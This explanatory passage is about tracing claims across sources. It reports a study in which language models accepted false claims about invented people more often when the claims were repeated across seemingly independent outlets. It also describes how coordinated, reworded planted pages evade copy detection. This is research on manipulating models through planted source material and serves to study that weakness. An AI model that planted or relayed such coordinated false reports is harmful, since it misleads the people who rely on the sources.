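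A text can also combine claims from different places. The plagiarism task in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a series of text-analysis competitions, includes passages that merge several sources. If the aggregator took the bankruptcy claim from the forum and the size of the debt from another page, an investigator would have to trace the two claims separately.

Matching reports deserve more weight if they are independent, but language models can misjudge this. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. One of them, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Telling it that the reports came from a single source made no significant difference. Given the same warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims, but it also stopped accepting true ones.

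Coordinated sources are even harder to trace. If the author of the planted page also pays two bloggers to report the bankruptcy in their own words, none of the three texts has to be a copy of another. Metales and colleagues tested this kind of collusion, and their methods for detecting copies did not help. Evidence that the sites share an owner, or that the same person paid both bloggers, might reveal the connection, but it would have to come from outside the texts.
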